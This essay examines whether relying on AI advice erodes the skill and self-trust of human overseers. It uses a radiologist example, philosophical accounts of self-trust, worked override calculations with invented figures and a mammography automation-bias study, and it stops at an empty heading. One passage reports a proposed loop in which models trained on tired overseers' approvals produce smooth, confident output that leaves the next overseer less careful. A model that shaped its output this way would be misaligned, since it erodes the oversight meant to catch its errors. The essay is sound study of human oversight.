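# Does relying on AI advice erode the self-trust that human overseers need to catch its errors?

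## What self-trust is and why checking an AI depends on it

Human oversight of an AI system means noticing when the system is wrong and stopping or correcting it. Hospitals, airlines, software companies and public offices mostly give that task to people who also use the system and take its advice daily because it is usually good. Researchers on automation have worried for decades that this habit makes people worse at checking. They worry partly about skill and partly about self-trust, which here means relying on one's own faculties and judgment in some domain, with enough confidence to act on the result.

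A radiologist reads chest scans with a program that draws a box around anything suspicious. On one scan the program draws nothing, but the radiologist sees a small spot in the left lung that looks like a lesion. The program has done well for months. Forty more scans are waiting, and calling the patient back means another test and a week of worry for someone who may be healthy. The radiologist can mark the spot or go on to the next scan.

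If the spot is a tumour, the outcome depends on four things that people easily confuse. The first is unaided skill, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI. The radiologist has to see the spot, and one who can no longer notice faint lesions will move on without knowing there was anything to disagree about.

Self-confidence is how likely a person thinks their own judgment is to be right, and researchers measure it with a rating or a choice. A radiologist may see a spot on a scan clearly and still think it's probably nothing because the AI program didn't draw a box around it.

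Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the judgments that a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence are right. A radiologist who feels 95% sure but is right 80% of the time is overconfident, and a drop to 80% confidence would be an improvement, so lower confidence is not harmful in itself. Because calibration is an average, it doesn't show whether someone can tell their correct judgments from their errors. A radiologist who feels 80% sure of every call and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but feels just as sure of the wrong calls as of the right ones.

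The last of these is readiness to override the AI, which means making a decision that goes against its output. A confident radiologist may still accept the AI's reading of the spot if overriding it means ten minutes of forms and nobody ever asks why an output wasn't overridden.

The share of the AI's misses that a person catches is the chance of seeing a lesion the AI missed, multiplied by the chance of acting on it once seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program misses 10 lesions. A radiologist who sees 8 of them and acts every time lets 2 through. If the radiologist's skill declines and they see only 5, then 5 get through. If they still see 8 but act on only half of them, 6 get through, and a test of how well they spot lesions would not reveal the problem. These figures may overstate how many the radiologist would see, since the lesions that the program misses may be hard for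 people too. They also leave out false alarms. A radiologist who overrides the program at every shadow would catch all 10 but send many healthy people for biopsies.

### Accounts of self-trust

Philosophers came to study self-trust through a general problem about knowledge. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), starts from the fact that nobody can show their own faculties to be reliable without using them. Descartes tried to solve this by proving that a good God exists who would not let him be wrong about what he perceived clearly, but he had to rely on clear perception to follow the proof. Foley thinks every later attempt has the same flaw. People trust their perception, memory and reasoning anyway, because any normal life requires it.

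Linda Zagzebski reaches a similar conclusion in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), where she summarises her 2012 book. She holds that basic trust in one's faculties is inescapable and rational, because everything a person calls a reason already depends on it.

An AI tool could not take away self-trust this basic. A radiologist who defers to the program on every scan still relies on their eyes to read the screen, on memory for the program's track record, and on reasoning to conclude that it is the better judge. But they can lose trust in a narrower ability. Foley's *Self-Trust* allows that a person can trust their mathematics and their social skills to different degrees. Foley also observes that trust in one's faculties and trust in one's opinions tend to transfer to each other. So a radiologist who keeps setting aside their opinions about faint lesions in favor of the program's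 will come to trust their eye for faint lesions less. On Foley's account, seeing a lesion used to be reason enough for the radiologist to think there was one, unless something counted against it, but now the sighting doesn't count without outside support.

Elizabeth Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, accepts most of this but complains that Foley worries too little about self-doubt. He expects that people who reflect on how they form beliefs will mostly end up endorsing their methods, but they might come to doubt them. An adviser with an excellent record could cause such doubt, because its users repeatedly see it judge better than they did.

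Zagzebski writes in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) that people can't step outside their own minds to compare a belief with the world, but they can detect mistakes by noticing when their mental states clash. Someone who remembers turning off the garden sprinklers, then hears them start, gives up the memory. The radiologist who sees a spot but no box around it faces the same kind of clash. Looking again could resolve it, but deciding that the spot was nothing would restore inner harmony just as well. *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015) makes this objection to Zagzebski, arguing that getting rid of dissonance is different from being rational and sometimes conflicts with it. In reply to critics who raised a related point, she says that a conscientious person is trying to get the truth, unlike someone who merely wants the conflict to end. On her view, then, erosion would look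 like a clash that no longer prompts reflection because the person always gives way to the AI.

A rival account says that all this describes mere reliance, the attitude we have to a shelf that holds our books. When we trust a friend, we also suppose that the friend cares, expect them to make a proper effort, and feel let down if they don't. On the rival account, people can trust themselves in the same way, by counting on themselves to care about getting an answer right, holding themselves to it, and reproaching themselves for a sloppy error. This makes them better at inquiry, much as people tend to try harder when others trust them. On this account, relying on AI would erode people's expectations of themselves. The radiologist can see as well as ever but no longer expects to be the one who finds the lesion, and so looks less carefully. This loss of effort could begin well before any loss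 of ability.

Alessandra Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, combines elements of both views. She counts three components of self-trust: reliance on one's faculties, whose failure can be a disappointment but not a betrayal; confidence in one's willpower to see an inquiry through; and a tendency to feel certain when one has reason to. She includes feelings because deliberation cannot decide when to stop deliberating. Any judgment that the evidence suffices would itself need evidence, and so on. In practice, people stop when they feel certain. That feeling responds to easily manipulated cues such as ease and familiarity, and even font size can make a statement seem truer. Tanesini does not draw this conclusion, but an AI's output could make a person feel certain before they have finished looking. She also describes a servile form of self-trust, in which people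 readily change their minds and adopt others' views uncritically.

Karen Jones's account of self-trust bears most directly on oversight. In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) describes self-trust as an attitude of optimism about one's competence in a particular domain, one that responds only slowly and imperfectly to one's judgment of one's own reliability. She compares this to the way a person once attacked by a dog may fear old, toothless Fido while sincerely judging him harmless. Similarly, people can believe they are reliable and still experience each decision as risky. They hesitate to assert things, brood on their competence and discount their own judgment, especially when somebody disagrees. People can also accept that they are unreliable and still feel safe.

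Nancy Daukas, the critic Jones was answering, had suggested that such people simply hold a hidden belief that contradicts what they say. If self-distrust were only a belief, evidence ought to fix it, and a hospital could restore a radiologist's confidence by showing them their hit rate. Jones thinks that reviewing past successes does little and that people need slow rehabituation. Her support is partly anecdotal, drawn from philosophers who had been through crises of confidence, and she conceded to Daukas that she had dismissed the role of belief too quickly. Still, on her account, a person who loses self-trust loses a pattern of response, which a briefing can't quickly restore.

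Jones (2021), in *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust*, says that self-trust protects people when it roughly tracks their competence, so more of it is not always better. For her, self-trust lies in what a person counts as a reason to revise a judgment, defer to someone else or withhold an opinion. People with too much self-trust seldom see such reasons, while people in a crisis of self-trust see them everywhere. When the program flags nothing, a good overseer would treat that as a reason to look again.

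### The erosion argument

The case that relying on AI advice undermines oversight has five steps.

1. Catching an AI's error takes a judgment that the person has formed independently of the AI.
2. Acting on that judgment against the AI takes self-trust.
3. Relying on the AI reduces practice, and with it unaided skill.
4. Relying on the AI lowers people's confidence in their own judgment.
5. So relying on the AI weakens oversight of it.

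In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task with little supervision. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they focus mostly on lost skill and attention and less on confidence.

The need for an independent judgment is the least controversial step, though it has exceptions. A person can catch some errors without having a view of their own, such as when a report contradicts itself. Independence is also easy to lose. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before they have made up their minds. Whether a person should defer to a more accurate adviser is a separate question. Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons, while Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference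 to AI*, thinks AI output should be one reason among several.

How much self-trust people need to act on their doubts about an AI depends partly on the workplace. If a hospital sent every disagreement between a radiologist and the program to a second radiologist, a hesitant radiologist would only have to report a doubt, which takes much less nerve than overruling the program alone.

The conclusion applies only to oversight. The argument gives reason to doubt that a human overseer will catch the AI's errors, but an excellent AI with a weakened overseer may still miss fewer tumours than a sharp radiologist working alone.

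This argument can blur automation bias and deskilling, two terms from the research on automation. Automation bias is following an automated cue, or the absence of one, against other available evidence. A radiologist who sees a spot but passes over it because the program drew no box makes an error of omission. One who orders a biopsy because the program boxed what looked to them like an ordinary blood vessel makes an error of commission. Deskilling is the loss of unaided skill through lack of practice. Automation bias can occur on the first day with a new program, in a person whose skill is intact, while deskilling shows up when the program is switched off and there is no cue to follow. Evidence of one is therefore not evidence of the other.

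### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

The skill half of the argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to take over.

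Bainbridge described how an experienced operator changes the level of a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become a beginner again. Operators are asked to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also depends on use. People quickly retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly don't retain classroom instruction without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Those later generations would not be deskilled in the sense used here, since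 they would never have had the skill. Bainbridge used "deskilled" mainly to describe a job that automation has reduced to monitoring.

Bainbridge's paper also raises a separate worry, which people often quote as if it were her whole argument. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An operator's attention can lapse in this way without any loss of skill. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, reduces Bainbridge's argument to the point that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at.

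Bainbridge's argument may carry over only partly to AI advice, because a radiologist who gets advice still looks at every scan, while a plant operator on automatic control does not touch the controls. She did write that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". The modern argument needs this claim, but she made it in one sentence and gave no data. The studies she cited on manual skill compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and she described none that followed the same people before and after automation. Her paper therefore makes the loss of skill plausible but does not establish how large or how fast it is, and both could differ a great deal between turning a valve and reading a scan.

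She said less about confidence, but she did mention a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought one result of skill is that operators know they can take over if they have to. On this view, confidence follows from skill, so operators who keep their skill should also keep their confidence.

### How good advice feeds the loop

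Confidence can also fall while skill stays the same. Suppose the radiologist agrees with the program on most scans, and the program usually turns out to be right when the two differ. Each time it does, the radiologist has some reason to rate the program higher and to think that making a separate judgment is hardly worth the trouble. Next time, they look at the program's boxes sooner. They then get less practice reading scans without the program, so their reading does get worse compared with the program's, and consulting it early becomes more sensible than before.

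None of these steps is foolish. Good advice drives the loop, because a program that got every fifth scan wrong would annoy its users into staying alert. Bainbridge made a related point when she wrote that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Losing a skill through reliance on AI is a particular problem for overseers, because they must still check the AI's work after they have stopped practising the skill themselves. In other settings, people have usually benefited from handing work to tools, and losing a skill that nobody will need again does little harm. Few drivers regret no longer being able to read a paper map, and much AI advice is probably similar. Overseers may also learn of their errors much later. A driver soon discovers that a map is wrong, but a missed lesion may come to light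 a year later in another clinic, if anyone connects it with the original scan.

Mitchell and colleagues answer a version of this objection, that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that keeping track of a long plan as it runs is far harder than judging a web page. This is a fair point about workload, but it does less to show that people's abilities decline over time. For that claim, they rely on self-reports and an EEG study of people who wrote essays with a language model.

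Mitchell and colleagues describe a second loop, which runs through the AI's training. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals of human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals can favour smooth, confident summaries, which are easy to skim and make the next overseer less careful. They present this as a possibility and don't report a system in which it has happened.

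### Skill and confidence can come apart

The two claims about what reliance does to people, that it reduces skill and that it lowers confidence, are empirical. Neither implies the other. If Jones is right that self-trust lags behind the facts, there should be people whose skill has gone and whose confidence has not, and also people in the opposite state. In the case of the unmarked lesion the combinations look like this:

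| | Confidence in own judgment holds | Confidence in own judgment falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided skill holds | Sees the lesion and marks it | Sees the lesion and lets the program's silence decide |
| Unaided skill falls | Sees nothing and feels sure the scan is clear | Sees nothing, or isn't sure, and goes with the program |

A radiologist in the bottom right may be well calibrated, because they are right to doubt themselves, but they can't serve as a check on the AI. The bottom left is probably the hardest to spot from outside, because the radiologist sounds like an expert and believes they are one. More practice with lesions would not help a radiologist in the top right, who can already recognize them.

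The two claims therefore need different studies. Comparing people's unaided work before and after a period with an AI tests for lost skill but doesn't measure confidence. A survey showing that people feel less sure of themselves can't distinguish harm from a healthy correction unless researchers also measured their accuracy. The kind of confidence researchers ask about also matters. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A person can become more willing to commit to an answer while relying less on their own judgment to reach it.

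## Disagreeing with an adviser that is usually right

Someone who loses confidence in their own judgment after months with a better adviser may just be assessing themselves more accurately. If a program reads chest scans more accurately than a radiologist does, she should expect to be wrong in most of their disagreements, and some self-doubt is sensible. This situation is plausible, since language models have outperformed doctors on some tests of diagnosis. But her chance of being wrong varies from one disagreement to another, and a short calculation shows when she should still overrule the program.

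### When an override pays

Suppose that every scan poses one yes/no question, whether it shows a lesion. The program answers correctly 95% of the time, and the radiologist, working alone, 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the program's being wrong about a scan makes her neither more nor less likely to be wrong about it. With these invented figures, 10,000 scans would divide up like this:

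| | Program right | Program wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist right | 7,600 | 400 |
| Radiologist wrong | 1,900 | 100 |

On a yes/no question, two readers disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. That happens on 2,300 scans, or 23%, and the program is right on 1,900 of them, or 83%. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* the human's, the program alone is right with probability *a*(1 − *h*) = 0.19 and the radiologist alone with probability *h*(1 − *a*) = 0.04, so the program is right in 0.19/0.23 of the disagreements. If she knows nothing about a scan except that she and the program disagree, she should accept its answer. She would be 95% accurate if she did so every time, 87.5% accurate if she tossed a coin over each disagreement, and 80% accurate if she always kept to her own view.

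Normally, though, she also knows how clear the spot looked. Suppose she overrides the program only when she feels sure. Some of her overrides will rescue a scan that the program got wrong, and others will spoil one that it got right. The chance of a rescue is *h*(1 − *a*) multiplied by the chance that she feels sure when she is right and the program wrong. The chance of a spoiled scan is *a*(1 − *h*) multiplied by the chance that she feels sure when she is wrong and the program right. Rescues outnumber spoiled scans if

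P(sure | she is right, AI wrong) / P(sure | she is wrong, AI right) > *a*(1 − *h*) / (*h*(1 − *a*)) = 4.75,

where the upright bar means "given that". So in disagreements she has to feel sure at least 4.75 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. The threshold is also the program's odds of being right, 19 to 1, divided by hers, 4 to 1.

Suppose she feels sure in half of the disagreements where she is right and in 5% of those where she is wrong, a ratio of 10. Then in 10,000 scans she corrects 200 of the AI's errors and overturns 95 of its correct answers. Joint accuracy rises by about one percentage point, to 96.05%, which removes about a fifth of the errors.

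More simply, when errors are independent, she should override if her chance of being right about this scan, before she considers the program's answer, is higher than the program's. If how sure she feels depends only on whether she is right, 97.6% of the answers she feels sure about are correct, which is higher than the program's 95%. She needs good calibration to apply this rule, because overconfidence would lead her to override when she shouldn't.

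The threshold moves quickly as the two accuracies change. Here her feeling of sureness stays as informative as before, at 50% and 5%:

| Program's accuracy | Radiologist's accuracy | Ratio needed | Joint accuracy if she overrides when sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 80% | 4.75 | 96.05% |
| 95% | 70% | about 8.1 | 95.3% |
| 99% | 80% | about 24.8 | 98.4% |

If her unaided accuracy falls to 70%, her overrides still help, but only slightly. If instead the developer improves the program to 99% accuracy, deferring every time would make her right 99% of the time. The same overrides would then add more errors than they correct, even though her skill and confidence have not changed.

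Changes in her confidence also affect joint accuracy. Suppose she reads as well as ever but now feels sure in only 10% of the disagreements where she is right and 1% of those where she is wrong. The ratio is still 10, so her overrides are as trustworthy as before, but she makes so few that joint accuracy falls back to 95.2%. Too much confidence is worse. If she felt sure in 90% of the disagreements where she is right and 30% of those where she is wrong, the ratio would be 3 and joint accuracy would be 92.9%, lower than if she never overrode the adviser.

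### Errors that overlap and errors that cost more

Assuming that the radiologist and the program err independently is generous, because a faint lesion behind a rib is hard for anyone to see. If radiologists labelled the scans that the program learned from, it may also share their blind spots. Suppose the radiologist is still right on 80% of all scans, but on only 40% of the ones that the program gets wrong. In 10,000 scans, she disagrees with the program and is right 200 times, and disagrees and is wrong 1,700 times. The ratio she needs rises to 8.5, and overriding when sure raises joint accuracy only to 95.15%. If she were wrong on every scan that the program gets wrong, she would be wrong in every disagreement, so no override could help.

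With an overall accuracy of 80%, she could correctly read all of the scans that the program gets wrong, or none of them. A hospital that wants to know whether she is a useful check therefore has to test her on those scans. Anchoring can increase the overlap between her errors and the program's if she sees its answer before she reads the scan.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, but missing a tumour usually does more harm than recalling a healthy patient. Suppose that half the scans show lesions, that each reader is equally accurate on scans with and without them, and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If she sees a lesion that the program hasn't marked, the ratio she needs drops from 4.75 to 0.475, so she should mark it even when she doesn't feel sure. If the program has marked a lesion that she doesn't see, the ratio rises to 47.5, and feeling sure is no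 longer enough to justify dismissing the mark.

When lesions are rare, by contrast, she has less reason to overrule the program. If only one scan in a hundred shows a lesion, most spots she sees but the program doesn't flag are false alarms. Even when she feels sure, marking such a spot is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. No general instruction to trust the AI, or to trust oneself, can suit all of these cases.

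### From trusting oneself to trusting others

The radiologist also needs a reason to give another reader's judgment any weight. Foley and Zagzebski both think that self-trust provides that reason. Foley points out that people absorb most of their beliefs from those around them and that human minds work in broadly similar ways. Someone who trusts their own opinions but distrusts everyone else's therefore risks inconsistency. Zagzebski appeals to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Other normal adults have the same natural desire for truth and the same general abilities, so a person who trusts their own faculties should by default trust other people's.

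Fricker rejects the consistency requirement. People rely on their own faculties because they have no choice, and that reason doesn't extend to relying on anyone else's. Similarly, someone who crosses a rotten bridge to escape a predator can consistently refuse to cross other rotten bridges when nothing is chasing them. A person might instead start from the belief that their own faculties are reliable, but Fricker thinks this gives them little more reason to trust other people's. The faculties humans share make them reliable about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in the room. On anything interesting, reliability depends on training, experience and care, which vary from person to person.

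Her objection seems right, especially for AI. A program that reads scans has no human upbringing or eyes, so an argument from similarity would hardly apply to it. Fricker's own view does apply to it. She holds that trust in an adviser should rest on evidence about that adviser, and that people should give up even a firm opinion when they have good grounds to think the other party is more expert. On this view, a documented track record on scans of the same kind is enough for the radiologist to owe the program deference, without any argument from self-trust, but only on scans the record covers.

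### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Fricker's view leaves open what the radiologist should do with her own reading once she has decided that the program is better. Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than adding to them, which she calls the preemption thesis. Someone is an authority for a person who conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski allows that inanimate things such as GPS can be authorities in this sense, though she thinks trust between people gives human authority something more.

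The thesis and the main argument for it both adapt the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of practical authority. Raz imagines someone taking financial advice about selling shares. A client who weighs a better adviser's opinion against their own, and sometimes goes their own way, will do worse over time than one who simply follows the advice. Similarly, the radiologist who tosses a coin over each disagreement gets 87.5% accuracy, against 95% for one who always defers. But the one who overrides only when sure gets 96.05%, so Raz's argument works only for people who can't tell their good calls from their bad ones well enough. Anyone who can would lose useful information by replacing their own reasons with the adviser's opinion.

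Zagzebski's theory may allow this. She says that a religious believer may conclude that their Church is no more likely than they are to be right about a particular teaching, though someone who often concluded this would come to doubt the Church's authority in general. A radiologist could likewise decide that the program is not an authority for her on scans where she feels sure.

Another objection comes from Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption but not Raz's argument for it. An investor can only sell or not sell, but someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. Doing so in some disagreements avoids the worst outcome, a false belief. For the radiologist, suspending judgment might mean passing the scan to a colleague. Suppose a correct report earns one point, a wrong one loses some number of points and a referral scores zero. In disagreements the program is right 19 times for every 4 times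 it is wrong, so referring all of them scores higher than deferring to the program only if an error loses more than 4.75 points. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgment too, and that a follower who does so whenever the authority does will still have the better record. This reply doesn't apply to a program that can only draw a box or leave the scan blank, because it has no way to suspend judgment.

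Lange thinks that preemption, in which an adviser's verdict replaces your own reasoning, is riskier with AI than with people. An expert may overlook something that a less expert person knows, and a program's excellent record makes it easy to assume that it has considered everything. Human experts also show that they may be wrong by hesitating or contradicting themselves, while many AI systems show no such signs. And a doctor who drops their own medical reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no grounds left to reason from. If a program reported a well-calibrated probability with each answer, the lack of hesitation would matter less, but the program could still overlook something the doctor knows.

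Lange turns his total-evidence view, on which AI output is one reason among several, into a rule. People should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage unless the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. He expects few current systems to earn this deference, with narrow medical imaging programs among those that come closest.

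Despite its name, the rule is close to preemption in everyday use. A radiologist who sees a spot on an ordinary patient's routine scan doesn't clearly meet any of the four conditions. She has the same image as the program, and her 80% reliability isn't comparable to its 95%. Under Lange's rule, she should apparently defer even when she feels sure, although with those figures, overriding the program when she feels sure improves the results. The rule works better if she knows something that isn't in the image, such as that the patient has been coughing blood.

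Even someone who defers completely to an adviser can use evidence the adviser lacks. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes treating an adviser as a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect the adviser would believe if they also had your extra evidence. So a radiologist who treats the program as a guru asks what it would output if it also had the patient's history. Sometimes she can find out by entering the new information, which Lange also recommends. If the program accepts only images, she has to estimate the answer, which requires her own medical judgment.

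Lange also claims that his account protects expertise, because people who may have to withhold deference must stay alert to reasons to withhold it. This shows that the rule requires skill, but people could still lose that skill. If the four conditions rarely arise, following the rule correctly looks much like accepting every output and provides about as much practice.

Aristotle's ethics suggests a different reason for people to keep making their own judgments, even with a superintelligence that never errs, if living well consists partly in reasoning well and good judgment takes practice. Some philosophers conclude that people should take such a system's advice seriously without deferring to it. People would first reach their own judgment, then study the system's answer and reasoning, compare the two, and usually give way where the system is clearly better.

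A critic may object that thinking first doesn't make a correct answer any more correct. Defenders point out that people sometimes walk when driving would be faster, since speed isn't always what they want. For an overseer, the benefits are more practical. Judging before she sees the program's answer stops it from shaping her own, and comparing the two gives her feedback. But the advice to judge first doesn't specify the hard part, which is how sure she should be before she refuses to defer to the program.

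### Oneself as one instrument among others

The override calculation treats the radiologist and the program both as instruments with known error rates. Roger White examines this attitude in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), where treating someone as a thermometer means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If people treat themselves this way too, it seems that they can't reasonably favour their own convictions over another person's unless they already have reason to think they are more reliable. White uses considerations about probability to argue that this predicament may be less bad than it looks. The radiologist's case gives one reason to agree. She is less reliable than the program overall, but she also knows how sure she feels, and her confidence sometimes justifies an override.

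David Enoch takes the opposite side in *Not just a truthometer* (2010), arguing that nobody can treat their own view as just another instrument's output. In *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Lee reconstructs Enoch's argument with two friends who regard each other as equally good judges of chocolate but disagree about which kind a café used in its mousse. People have to use their own judgment to decide how far to trust anyone, so much of their evidence about a friend's reliability is how often the friend seems right to them. When the two disagree, each friend thinks the other has made a mistake, and that is some reason to trust the other less. Enoch insists that the reason is the mistake itself, not the disagreement, which would count equally against both opinions.

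Lee replies that the friends know they are fallible, and that each can see he looks mistaken to the other. Once they take this into account, neither may favour his own judgment, except in the rare and unrealistic case of someone who can't appreciate these facts.

Enoch's argument is about equals, and the kind of scoring he describes can go badly wrong when the adviser is superior. If the radiologist never learned how her patients fared and marked the program against her own readings, she would count every disagreement as its error, and a program that was 95% accurate would look 77% accurate to her. She needs biopsies and later scans to correct that estimate. Enoch could answer that she uses her own judgment to interpret those as well. He would be right, but his point would then be compatible with deference. She can't treat her judgment as a whole as just another instrument, because she uses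 it to assess the instruments, but she can still use it to conclude that she is worse than the program at spotting faint lesions.

Marušić and Stephen White (2023), in *Disagreement and alienation*, raise a different worry about how this attitude affects a person's relation to their own thinking. They discuss David Christensen's example of two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen holds that neither should use the disputed calculation to judge the other's answer, so each should think himself about 50% likely to be right. Marušić and White object that each friend then has to treat his own conclusion as a mere psychological fact about himself, which they call self-alienation. Nobody can reason like that all the time, because at some point a person has to draw a conclusion and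 not just note an inclination to draw it.

The radiologist would make this shift by going from "there is a lesion" to "I am inclined to see a lesion, and I am right 80% of the time". The calculation needs both thoughts, because her reading is informative only if she looked at the scan and tried to decide what was there. If losing enough disagreements taught her to skip that step and wait for the program's answer, there would be no second reading to weigh. She can safely treat herself as an instrument with a known accuracy once she has reached a judgment and is deciding what to do with it, but if she does so while reading the scan, she may stop reaching judgments at all.

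Treating oneself as an instrument also has a more technical limit. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* applies the approach to reasoning in general and argues that it can't coherently accommodate rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. A radiologist who wonders how often she misses lesions can check her record, but that record can't resolve doubts about how anyone ought to weigh evidence.

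### When self-distrust is accurate

One objection to the erosion argument is that if the AI really is better, a radiologist who trusts herself less has become better calibrated. On this view, her loss of self-trust is learning rather than damage.

The objection holds for the average disagreement. A radiologist who still felt 80% confident after the program had contradicted her would be badly overconfident, because she is right in only 17% of such cases. But with the original figures, she is right in 68% of the disagreements in which she feels sure and in 10% of the rest. Accurate self-distrust would preserve this distinction, whereas a general loss of confidence would lead her to defer on all 2,300 disputed scans, including the 200 on which her sure overrides would have corrected the program's error. If self-trust follows the evidence as imperfectly as Jones thinks, being wrong in many disagreements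 may lower a person's confidence even where it was well founded.

Accurate self-distrust also depends on information that people often lack. Machuca (2024) argues that in real disputes people have limited or inaccurate information about their own standing and their opponent's, so self-trust can rarely justify favouring their own view. The same lack of information makes it hard for the radiologist to know that she should defer to the program on a particular kind of scan. Machuca recommends suspending judgment, but unless she can refer the scan to someone else, she has to report it one way or the other.

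The objection is much stronger with the 99% program. Even when she feels sure, she would be right in only 29% of her disagreements with it, so if only accuracy mattered, she should never override it.

The usual reply is that always deferring removes the check. If a radiologist accepts every output, the hospital would get the same results without her. The 99% figure also describes past performance. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the program's accuracy on the new images drops to 70%, while hers stays at 80%. A radiologist who still read each scan for herself would notice that disagreements had risen from about 21% to 38%. By overriding the program when she was sure, she would keep joint accuracy at about 81%. One who always deferred would be right 70% of the time, and the hospital's records would show perfect agreement between her and the program, which a manager could easily take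 as a sign that nothing was wrong.

That reply fails if something else does the checking. A hospital that follows up its patients and regularly compares a random sample of the program's answers with biopsy results can discover the problem with the scanner without relying on anyone's readiness to override the program. But the hospital may discover the problem later than an alert radiologist would, so the reply still has some force where errors do harm quickly or outcomes take years to emerge.

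It also fails if the overseer can't catch the program's errors. Encouraging her to trust herself won't give her that ability if her errors largely overlap with the program's, or if she feels about as sure when she is wrong as when she is right. Her presence may even do harm if colleagues look less carefully because they believe a human has already checked the result.

The check may also lower her overall accuracy. With the 99% program, overriding it when she is sure loses about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary scans. When the program is at 70%, overriding gains about 11 points. The overrides improve accuracy overall only if at least one scan in twenty comes from a period when the program is performing that badly. If such periods are rarer, she could record her own reading before seeing the program's and then let its answer stand. That would reveal a jump in disagreements without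 adding errors, though it would take almost as much of her time as reading the scans without the program.

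## Mammogram readers given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists could catch an AI's errors when reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, though the system was simulated. For each mammogram, the radiologist had to choose a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

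Accuracy fell steeply on those 12 mammograms for readers at every level of experience. *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, an article in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, reports how long each group had been reading mammograms.

| Group | Readers | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
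| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the cases wrong. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said this surprised him.

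The same figures show roughly how much the readers' own judgment added. On average, a very experienced reader was right in about 5.5 of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions and wrong in about 5 of the 28 with correct ones. That is 71% correct overall, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion. An inexperienced reader was right in 2.4 of the 12 and wrong in 5.7 of the 28, or about 62% correct overall. Inexperienced readers would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they couldn't tell which ones to reject.

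A wrong rating on one of the 12 cases doesn't prove that the reader followed the suggestion, since she might have been wrong without it. But Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high. The inexperienced group averaged 4.0 on this score, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2, so the suggestions clearly influenced the beginners.

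Inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their confidence in their own ratings at 2 out of 10. They were also less confident than either of the other groups, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may have made them more likely to follow bad advice. This fits the claim that overriding an AI takes self-trust, but the least confident readers also had the least practice, and the comparison can't separate the effects of confidence and experience. It also can't show that the AI lowered anyone's confidence, because nobody read without it and a radiologist with five months' experience of mammograms may be unsure of herself anyway.

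### What the missing baseline hides

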